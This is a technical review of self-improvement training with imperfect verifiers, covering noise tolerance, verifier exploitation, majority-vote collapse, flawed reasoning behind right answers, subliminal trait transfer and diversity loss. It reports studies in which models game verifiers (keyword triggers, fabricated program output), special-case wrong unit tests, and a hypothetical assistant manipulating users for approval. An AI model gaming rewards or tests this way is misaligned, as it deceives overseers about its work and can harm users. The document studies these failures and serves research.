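Most experiments on faulty verifiers use online reinforcement learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on MBPP, where each Python problem has three unit tests. With a chosen probability, they inverted every test result for a group of attempts at a problem. They redrew these errors each time the problem came up, and evaluated the model on 90 other problems using the true test results.

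With accurate tests, the model's average score late in training was 89.0%. The average was within one point of that at every error rate tested from 5% to 20%, 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and sharply lower at 40%. These are averages over three to six runs, and the uncertainty is larger than the differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

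The algebra of GRPO explains part of this tolerance. Inverting a whole group's results reverses the sign of every advantage A in that group. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

When 20% of groups are inverted, the update still points in the right direction on average, with 60% of its full strength. This result is exact only without GRPO's limit on update size and the penalty for answers in the wrong format. Errors that vary within a group can also change which answers look better, and they seem to do more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the final score was 88.3% when whole groups were inverted, 86.3% when results for single programs were inverted, and 85.2% when individual test results were inverted. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

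Filtered fine-tuning has no negative updates to cancel the mistaken ones. If the verifier inverts a group's verdicts, the program stores the wrong answers and discards the right ones. The odds formula still predicts progress. At a 20% error rate, the verifier accepts 80% of right answers (s = 0.8) and 20% of wrong ones (e = 0.2), so each round multiplies the odds by four. Accuracy would rise from 30% to 63% in one round and 87% in two. Random errors should therefore slow learning without stopping it in filtered fine-tuning too, but the one-point margin may not carry over.

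### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, online training can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the verifier's reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

r̂ = (r − e) / (s − e)

In the running example, an accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.06 and a rejected one gets −0.12. A right answer therefore gets 0.95 × 1.06 − 0.05 × 0.12 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong answer gets about 0. These averages match the true rewards.

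Their second correction needs only the false-negative rate, 1 − s. It gives accepted answers a weight of 1 − s and rejected ones a weight of −s, or 0.05 and −0.95 in the example. A small language model is used to estimate the rate during training by rechecking a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Both corrections improved mathematical reasoning under artificial and real verifier errors, and the second was more stable when errors were frequent.

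Filtered fine-tuning can't use either correction directly, because both rely on negative weights for rejected answers. Giving every accepted answer the same new weight would leave the proportion of right and wrong examples unchanged.

The derivations also assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, which isn't true of real verifiers. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. They found that their corrections still helped when errors depended on the particular answer, but the corrections then account only for the average error rate. A model that learns to use the phrase more often will change that average.

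### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B reached a peak score of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. This is what would happen if the model learned to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems, but there was only one run per judge.

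In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models were right about 20% of the time before training and 90% after training with an accurate verifier. The researchers then added one systematic error at a time to the verifier and trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

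| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

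The false negatives did little lasting damage. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

False positives were harder to recover from, because the models learned to trigger them. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the reward no longer favored exact ones.

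The two keywords had different effects because they led the models to behave differently. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, but a model rewarded for "python" wrote a program and invented its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate the *conditional advantage* of a trigger phrase t:

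C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain t

Here A* is the advantage an answer would have under a perfect verifier. A negative value means answers containing the phrase tend to be worse than the others. Phrases that were common before training and had a negative value led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

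The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one comparison, the researchers narrowed the range of approximate answers the verifier accepted, so that it lay only above or only below the right answer. The verifier then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but OLMo ended up much worse, apparently because the one-sided error taught it to overestimate or underestimate.

### Would filtered fine-tuning collapse too?

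The plateau should carry over from online training, because filtering has no effect once the verifier accepts everything.

Collapse is less certain, but a calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose 5% of answers use a trick that always passes the verifier but is always wrong, while the other 95% are honest attempts that succeed one time in five. After filtering, the trick makes up 21% of the accepted answers. If the model picks up the trick immediately but does not get better at the honest method, the trick's share of accepted answers rises to 57% in the next round and 87% in the one after. If the model improves quickly at the honest method, the trick spreads more slowly. The outcome depends on whether the trick or the honest method is easier to learn. Egashira and colleagues tested only online methods.

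In the experiments, using an accurate verifier once every ten steps was enough to restore most of the lost progress in runs that would otherwise have plateaued. A run that would have collapsed required it every second step. The models usually kept the trigger phrase but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

For expert iteration, this suggests having people check a sample of the accepted answers after every round, since a check before training can miss an error that spreads later. If 20% of the accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 will usually estimate that share to within about 8 percentage points. Checking the sample takes far less work than labelling every step, but it will probably miss a rare error that is only beginning to spread.

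### Weak tests for code

Verifying programs with tests can produce many false positives. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. Singh and colleagues used APPS tests as the verifier for ReST-EM, so some of the programs they accepted were probably wrong too, though they used only introductory problems.

A program that is correct on typical inputs can pass weak tests even if it is too slow on unusual ones. For example, one problem asks for the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. Following each node's path separately is fast enough on most random trees, but not on a large tree that forms a single long chain.

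To catch such programs, He and colleagues have a language model come up with flawed solutions and write code that generates inputs to make those solutions fail. The model also writes small test cases directly and produces programs that generate larger random ones. The researchers get the expected outputs from up to eight human-written solutions, and keep a test set only if the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Generating the tests costs about $0.23 per problem, but the method only works for problems people have already solved.

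The researchers compared their tests with those of the existing TACO dataset by submitting programs to the original competition sites or running the official tests. They measured *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are correct. This is a′ in the formula above, the accuracy a generator would reach if it reproduced its accepted programs exactly.

| Programs written by | Difficulty | TACO tests | HARDTESTGEN tests |
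|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Easiest level | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Level 4 and above | 17.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | Easiest level | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o | Level 4 and above | 63.3% | 82.4% |

On the hardest problems, more than four fifths of the smaller model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. The same tests had much higher precision on GPT-4o's programs, as the formula predicts for a generator that is right more often. A verifier's precision on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its precision on another.

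He and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own solutions. They used about 5,000 problems on which at least one of five attempts passed the new tests and at least one failed. They trained one model on a passing attempt at each problem, a second on a failing attempt and a third on an attempt chosen at random.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
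| Failing attempts | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random attempts | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passing attempts | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Training on passing attempts produced the best of the three trained models, but even this lowered accuracy on a single attempt, though it raised the chance of success within ten. The evaluation had only 105 problems, so several differences could be due to chance. The experiment also used the same tests to sort all three sets, so it shows the value of filtering but does not compare strong tests with weak ones.

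That comparison comes from online training with GRPO on about 5,000 problems. Training with TACO's tests lowered pass@1 to 37.0%, while training with the new tests raised it to 39.4%. The difference was larger at pass@10, which was 57.1% with TACO's tests and 64.8% with the new ones.

### Convergence to the verifier's bias

The odds formula assumes that the generator reproduces the accepted answers exactly, so a fixed set of errors has its full effect in one round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which a biased verifier keeps influencing the generator over many rounds.

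Their model is linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list of inputs x by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results. The true coefficients are θ*, and real observations contain random noise. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a first estimate of the coefficients to a limited amount of real data.
2. Use the current estimate, plus fresh noise, to generate synthetic values of y.
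3. Keep each value that lies close enough to what the verifier expects. The verifier's expectations follow from its own coefficients, θ_c.
4. Fit a new estimate to the accepted values alone, and return to step 2.

The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. Even with a somewhat biased verifier, one round can improve the estimate if filtering reduces the random error left over from the small real dataset by more than the bias adds.

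Over many rounds, the bias wins. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the estimate after k rounds, θ_k, and the verifier's coefficients satisfies

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling error

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit from round to round, the sampling error vanishes and the estimate converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change the end point.

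Suppose a model estimates one coefficient, whose true value is 10. The verifier's value is 9, and the model's first estimate is 13. If each round halves the distance between the estimate and the verifier's value, the next four estimates are 11, 10, 9.5 and 9.25. The error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then grows towards 1. The final model is still better than the first, but worse than it was after two rounds. If the first estimate had been 10.5, the final model would have been worse than the first.

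The verifier continues to affect the estimate in later rounds because the generator adds fresh noise around each new estimate, so there are always samples to reject. A language model also produces new variations after each round, which makes a similar drift plausible. But the theorem assumes a single true set of coefficients and a verifier whose preferences have a fixed centre. A judge that favours a certain style fits the second assumption better than a set of unit tests does.

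The researchers also tested the idea on a small image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second network judged how realistic the generated digits looked, and the generator trained on the top 10%. With a strong judge, its images became almost as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. With weaker judges, quality levelled off early or declined.

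In a language experiment, a model with 135 million parameters trained for 15 rounds on those of its own news summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones. Its scores on new articles rose and then levelled off. The rise fits the prediction of early gains, but the plateau is weak evidence for convergence to a bias, because any of the causes discussed earlier could also produce it.

### When the majority vote is the verifier

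A model can also check its own answers by majority voting, which keeps only the answers that match the most common one for each problem. If the most common answer is right, this filter keeps all the right answers and no wrong ones. But if 40% of the answers agree on a wrong result and 30% are right, it removes every right answer in the first round.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this vote as the reward for online reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem and was rewarded for each one whose answer matched the majority's. On three mathematics datasets, accuracy on new problems at first rose about as fast as it did when rewards were based on the correct answers, and it peaked at roughly double the original model's accuracy.

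On the hardest dataset, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers continued to improve the model. The reward for agreement jumped at the same time, because the model had begun to get perfect agreement without doing any mathematics, by writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

Voting on each problem separately would only reinforce the model's most common answer to that problem. For the model to give the same answer to every problem, training on one problem must change its answers to others through the shared weights. Consistent with this, the collapse did not occur when the researchers trained the model on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They suggest that the model quickly settled on one answer to each problem and then had nothing left to learn.

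Three changes avoided or delayed the collapse:

- Stopping early worked well, using true answers to 1% of the problems to detect the peak.
- Taking the votes once from the original model, and never updating them, kept training stable with similar accuracy.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems allowed improvement to continue for three passes through the data.

Of these, fixed votes are most like expert iteration with a stored answer key. The key can't change to suit the model, but any wrong answers in it remain.

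### Training the generator and verifier together

A majority vote can't reveal an error that most of the answers share. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this problem the *consensus trap*. When they trained with TTRL, an earlier voting method, they found that the majority answer was right on about 70% of problems and did not become more accurate during training. The share of individual answers that received the correct reward fell from about 95% to 80%.

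The reward can be more accurate than the majority vote because wrong answers can differ from each other. If the majority answer is 53 and another solution gives 60, and both are wrong, the second solution correctly gets no reward. This happens less often as the answers become more alike. Filtered fine-tuning would not benefit in the same way, because it discards rejected answers and every answer it accepts on that problem is wrong.

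CoVerRL tries to escape the trap by training one model to solve problems and to check solutions:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The same model examines solutions that give this answer. If it doesn't judge most of them correct, the program drops the problem.
3. For the remaining problems, training rewards the model for accepting solutions with the majority answer and rejecting one with the least common answer.
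4. When the model judges a solution wrong, it writes revisions, which earn a reward if they reach the majority answer.
5. GRPO updates the model on its solutions, judgements and revisions together.

With Qwen3-1.7B, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. The table shows average accuracy on four tests, three in mathematics and one in science.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after checking and revision |
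|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

The improvement in first answers suggests that cleaner labels helped the generator itself, although the model also practised checking and revising. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging its own solutions to MATH problems also rose, from 54.0% to 86.5%.

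The verifier still learns from the vote, so when most solutions share a mistake and the program keeps the problem, training rewards the model for accepting that mistake. The method therefore works only if the majority is right often enough for the verifier to learn general signs of sound reasoning, which it can then use to reject wrong majority answers on other problems. A misconception that affects the model's answers to most problems of a certain type would probably survive, because neither the votes nor the judgements add outside information about it.

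## What passes the filter when only the final answer is checked?

Checking only the final answer lets through badly reasoned solutions that end in the right answer, even when the answer key has no mistakes. It also doesn't test for other things a model might learn from the text, such as a habit of thinking about how to get past the tests. People who label each step would catch some of these problems.

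### Lucky answers on hard questions

Suppose that a model writes a fully sound solution with probability c, and that a flawed solution still reaches the right answer with probability ρ. For a blind guess among five options, ρ is 0.2. As with wrong answers under a faulty verifier, the flawed share of the accepted solutions is

F = (1 − c)ρ / [c + (1 − c)ρ]

If a model reasons soundly to the answer of a hard five-option question in 5% of attempts (c = 0.05) and guesses at random in the rest, 100 attempts contain on average 5 sound solutions and 19 lucky guesses. A filter that checks only the final answer accepts all 24, so 79% of the accepted solutions are guesses.

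| Chance of a sound solution | Two options (ρ = 0.5) | Five options (ρ = 0.2) | Open numerical answer (ρ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 44% | 4% |
| 5% | 90% | 79% | 16% |

The 0.01 for open answers is only an illustration, but hand checks of real solutions show the same trend. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a check of 20 MATH questions at each of five difficulty levels. Among solutions with the right answer, the reasoning was wrong or incomplete in under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, with an average of 8%. Heavy sampling also adds solutions to the training set for problems that the model rarely gets right. For problems where only one of 256 samples had the right answer, the researchers estimated that 30% of those correct samples were flawed.

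Yes-or-no questions are especially easy to get right for bad reasons. *CHAMP* (2024) is a set of competition-level problems on which annotators marked the first wrong step in the models' solutions. Four models, including GPT-4, gave correct answers much more often than they wrote fully correct solutions.

Better models make fewer of these errors but still make some. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell as final-answer accuracy rose, then stayed at about 20%, though this estimate came from a trained model rather than from people. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested stronger models on 32 questions for which every correct answer from a weaker model had rested on faulty reasoning. GPT-5-thinking used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro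 in 8 of 27 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The researchers chose these questions because they invite this failure, so the rates on ordinary questions should be lower, and newer models may do better.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that solutions with correct final answers but flawed reasoning may limit self-improvement, because a model can seem to learn correct reasoning when it is only learning to give correct answers. Testing this requires training a model on filtered answers and then reading its reasoning.

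### Expert iteration against human solutions

Uesato and colleagues did this in 2022 with a 70-billion-parameter model and the word problems of GSM8K. Their answer-only version was close to STaR without hints. The model started with five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each problem and was trained on every one with the right final answer. They mainly compared it with a model fine-tuned on the dataset's human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because people wrote every step.

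At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. For each model, annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with correct final answers.

The experiment used two kinds of reward model. The outcome-trained one learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process-trained one learned from human labels on the steps. In some runs, the reward model was also used to select the training examples for expert iteration.

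| Training | What chose the final solution | Flawed reasoning among right answers | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, answer check | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Expert iteration, answer check | Outcome-trained model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | Process-trained model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
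| Expert iteration, outcome-trained model | Outcome-trained model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration with process-trained model | Process-trained model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The models in the first two rows differ by about one point in final answers but by more than eight in reasoning. Out of 200 right answers, the answer-only model reached about 40 through flawed reasoning and the other model about 23. However, the annotators often disagreed. If a solution counts as flawed only when both annotators found a mistake, the shares are 7.9% for the answer-only model and 4.8% for the other. If one annotator is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%. The answer-only model does worse under either rule, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

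One flawed solution concerns a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly computed 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day and 6 × 2 = 12 over two days, but between these steps it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", which makes no sense. Nothing in the training discouraged such sentences, because the answer check never penalized them.

If every wrong final answer comes from a flawed solution, the first row of the table implies that 39% of flawed solutions still reached the right answer. The majority vote inflates this figure because it favours solutions that agree on an answer. Even so, ρ on these word problems seems far above the 0.01 in the earlier table.

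Selecting training examples with the outcome-trained reward model instead of the answer key reduced flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. This run used no human step labels, and the only human solutions it used were the five in the prompt. The remaining gap to the process-supervised models is within the disagreement between raters.

The reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its predictions agreed more often with human step labels (85% of the time) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the network than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually hurts the result. If the questions had yes-or-no answers, many bad solutions would be labelled as successes, and a reward model could learn to score them highly.

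Uesato and colleagues suggest that sound reasoning steps also make it easier to tell when an answer is reliable. When a model could decline to answer the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, errors on the rest fell about fivefold for models trained on human solutions, but only about threefold for the answer-only model.

### Recomputing the steps by program

A program can also check some of the reasoning directly. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K for five rounds, with eight solutions per problem, and kept a solution only if it passed four checks:

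1. The final number matches the answer key.
2. At least 80% of the equations that the program can extract are true.
3. No quantity changes by more than half between two mentions that lie more than two steps apart.
4. Counts of people or things are whole and not negative, and parts add up to the whole where the program can tell.

In the first round, 78% of the solutions had the right answer and 52% passed all four checks, so the extra checks removed about a third of the solutions that an answer check alone would have kept. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

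| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Answer only | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| All four checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

The answer-only loop levelled off after two rounds, while the loop with all four checks was still improving after five. Repeated evaluations of one model varied by one or two points, so the final gap of 5.2 points is probably real. On MATH problems, which were not in the training data, the answer-only loop finished at 46.2% and the loop with all four checks at 51.2%.

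Zhang's figures also bear out the mathematical prediction that flawed solutions keep their share when the filter can't detect the flaw. Among solutions with the right answer, 15.9% failed the equation check in the first round, and 15.3% still failed it after five rounds of answer-only filtering. With all four checks, the figure fell to 9.1%, although a model trained on solutions that pass a check should be expected to get better at passing it.

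Zhang calls the rejected solutions "lucky guesses", but some may have been rejected because of quirks in the text-matching rules. Muddled solutions should tend to fail several checks at once, yet failures on the three checks were almost unrelated. The pass rates for equations, consistency and constraints were 84.1%, 87.2% and 91.8%, so 67.3% of solutions would pass all three if failures were independent, and 66.3% actually did. Zhang's manual audit put false rejections at only 1.8% to 3.5%, but Zhang doesn't make clear what total these percentages refer to.

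The checks might also help by making the model's solutions shorter, rather than by improving its reasoning. A long solution has more chances to break a rule, so the filter probably removes more of the long ones. The test cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens, so a model that learned to write shorter answers would score higher. Training a control model on equally short solutions without the extra checks would settle this. The study has one author and covers one small model, so it needs to be replicated.

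Several kinds of error get past the program:

- A solution with five equations can contain a false one, because four out of five meets the 80% threshold. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning was stricter here, since it discarded any solution with a wrong calculation.
- Solutions with no extractable equation pass the second check automatically. In the first round, this applied to about 22% of the solutions with right answers.
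- Sums written out in words ("five times three") escape the parser.
- True equations can answer the wrong question. The sentence about the face masks would pass, and so would the solution about the language class that subtracted the wrong students and still reached 12.

A human labeller would easily catch the last kind. Zhang suggests combining the program with a process reward model that scores how a solution breaks the problem down, which a calculator can't judge.

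### Honest programs with bad intentions

A model can learn something unwanted from a correct solution. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) showed this with coding problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by *hacking*, which here means treating that one input as a special case.

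The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. Under this prompt it hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers kept only honest programs. They sampled ten solutions per problem, used a language model to remove the hacks, and then looked through the data by hand, which caught two or three more. This left 146 examples.
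3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind, even though none of the programs in its training data was a hack. Hacking fell when the training data still included the system prompt.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers. The model wrote that it might have to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote a program that correctly returned the largest. An outcome check would accept this sample because the program is correct, though a person labelling the steps would probably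 have marked the plan as bad.

The effect depends on the starting model. When the researchers trained other models on the same data, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. But in every case, removing the system prompt from the training data led to more hacking than keeping it.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and describes this mechanism as almost certainly not the reason leading models hack today. Readers raised two good objections. One reader asked for a run on the programs alone, without the reasoning, to show whether the reasoning causes the effect. The lead researcher agreed this would be valuable, but the post doesn't include it. Another reader pointed out that the comparison with a model trained on 100% hacks, which hacked only slightly more, is unfair because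 that model was trained with the system prompt in place.

The procedure is the same as distilling a revision. A revision prompt that reports a failed test also directs the model's attention to the tests. Nobody has shown that ordinary revision data increase hacking, but filtering the answers would not be enough to rule out an increase.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could find the suspicious sentences in the hacking experiment, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the basic experiment. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt saying, for instance, that it loves owls, and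 continues lists of random numbers. A filter keeps only correctly formatted numbers. A "student", which starts as the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of these lists and is then asked to name its favourite animal. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the prompt.

The reproduction confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to preferences for actors and politicians and to lists of chess moves. In the most extreme example, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. A simple classifier trained to distinguish numbers from a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones did barely better than chance. Labelling such data line by line would not help, because no individual line is wrong.

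But the effect varies widely across models and animals. Gemma3-4B showed less of it than Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. For three animals, including the elephant, Qwen became less likely to name the animal its teacher favored. Its answers about animals also got worse in general. Only half were still a plain answer to the question, down from 99%.

A trait passes from teacher to student only if the two have the same starting weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarizes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that a single small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same base parameters towards the teacher. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that researchers have not observed this transfer when the two come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence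 that a few tokens cause most of the transfer in text, at positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

Expert iteration meets the condition, since the generator is its own teacher. The simplest loop may do little harm, because a model that trains on its own answers under its normal prompt has no new trait to pick up. Two variants look riskier. ReST-EM restarts from the base model each round, and the theorem implies that training on the previous model's answers will move the fresh copy towards that model, including its unwanted traits, so restarting does not reliably remove them. In revision, the teacher is the same model with extra text in its prompt, which is also how van der Weijden and colleagues made their teachers. Training on the corrected answers could therefore also pass on any attitude that the feedback induces.

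These inferences come from experiments in which researchers planted a strong trait and distilled it once. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists as an open question whether traits survive several rounds of distillation.

A student that writes its own training text can still pick up its teacher's preferences if it learns from the teacher's probabilities. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that after about 5,000 such samples, every student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than its control did, with median increases of 0.09 to 0.31.

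A language model can also pass on a trait just by grading. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi used GRPO to train small models to write made-up words or numbers. The outputs were scored by a judge, a copy of the student's own base model with a preference for one animal. The student saw none of the judge's writing, yet its preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 experimental settings. The shifts were small. One that they give as an example of the scale changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family. An answer key gives every right answer the same score, so it has no such preference to pass on. This is another reason to use one rather than have a model grade its own work.

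One partial remedy is to penalize moving away from the starting model and relax the penalty over the course of training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this substantially reduces unwanted traits and keeps much of the improvement on the task. Testing for the traits afterwards is hard, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait sometimes shifts a different trait in the student more than it shifts the same one.

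### Where an answer check can replace step labels

How often accepted solutions contain wrong steps depends mainly on ρ, the chance that a flawed solution still passes. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, each right 95% of the time, so that 36% of attempts have no errors. In long arithmetic, a flawed attempt passes only if a second error exactly cancels the first. If this happens once in a thousand flawed attempts, only 0.2% of accepted solutions contain a mistake, and labelling the steps would waste money. If one in five flawed attempts passes, as with a five-option question, 26% of accepted solutions contain a mistake.

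Formal proof is the best case because a proof checker such as Lean's tests every step. This makes ρ zero, and accepting the final proof amounts to complete, automated process supervision. But if the model reasons in ordinary language before writing the proof, the checker doesn't test that reasoning, and the hacking experiment suggests that training on it can still have side effects.

Checking only the final answer is less safe for grade-school word problems than it looks, because a model can get the numbers right and the explanation wrong. This may not matter if users need only the number, but it does matter for a tutoring system, and the results of Uesato and colleagues support using at least an outcome-trained reward model in that case. For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that are hard for the model, checking the answer is a poor substitute for checking the reasoning.

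Checking only the outcome fails most seriously when bad behaviour earns approval more often than good behaviour. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that trains on users' reported satisfaction and can raise it by manipulating them. Manipulation could then pass the filter more often than honest help, and each round of training would make it more common.

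## Does diversity collapse?

Training on accepted answers can make a model's outputs more alike, even when every accepted answer is sound. Researchers use "diversity" to mean variety of wording, variety of solution methods, or coverage. Coverage matters most to expert iteration because a problem the model no longer solves adds nothing to the next round's training data.

### Three properties and how to measure them

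One measure of variety in wording counts the different runs of one to five words in a set of answers, called distinct n-grams. Another measure uses a second network to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar these lists are on average, so paraphrases count as near-duplicates.

Researchers can measure variety of methods by using a program to extract the calculations from each solution. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and counted the distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. Coverage is pass@k at large k, so measuring it requires only a verifier and many samples.

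A model that solves the pencil problem in a hundred different phrasings, but always by computing 60 − 17, varies its wording and uses a single method. It still has full coverage of that problem, whereas a model that gives a hundred different wrong answers has no coverage despite their variety.

Coverage can also fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems half of the time, so that its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, pass@1 rises to 60% and pass@10 falls to 60%. Dang and colleagues express this as a bound. If m is the average pass rate and v is its variance across problems, then for k of 2 or more

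average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − m)² + v]^(k/2)

A higher average pass rate raises the bound, and more unequal rates lower it. The bound is exact at k = 2 but can be very loose for larger k. For the trained model in the example, the bound on pass@10 is 99%, far above the true 60%.

### How a loop loses a correct method

Exact filtering keeps correct methods in their original proportions, so two methods that start at a 2:1 ratio stay at 2:1. Any loss of diversity among correct methods comes from how a real loop samples, selects and trains.

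Low-temperature sampling is one cause of lost diversity. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model always solves the pencil problem and computes 60 − 17 twice as often as it sets aside a full box. If every round uses temperature 0.7 and the model fits the samples exactly, the ratio of the first method to the second after n rounds is 2 to the power (1/0.7)^n.

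| Round | Common method : rarer method | Share of the rarer method |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 : 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 2.7 : 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4.1 : 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 7.5 : 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 62 : 1 | 1.6% |

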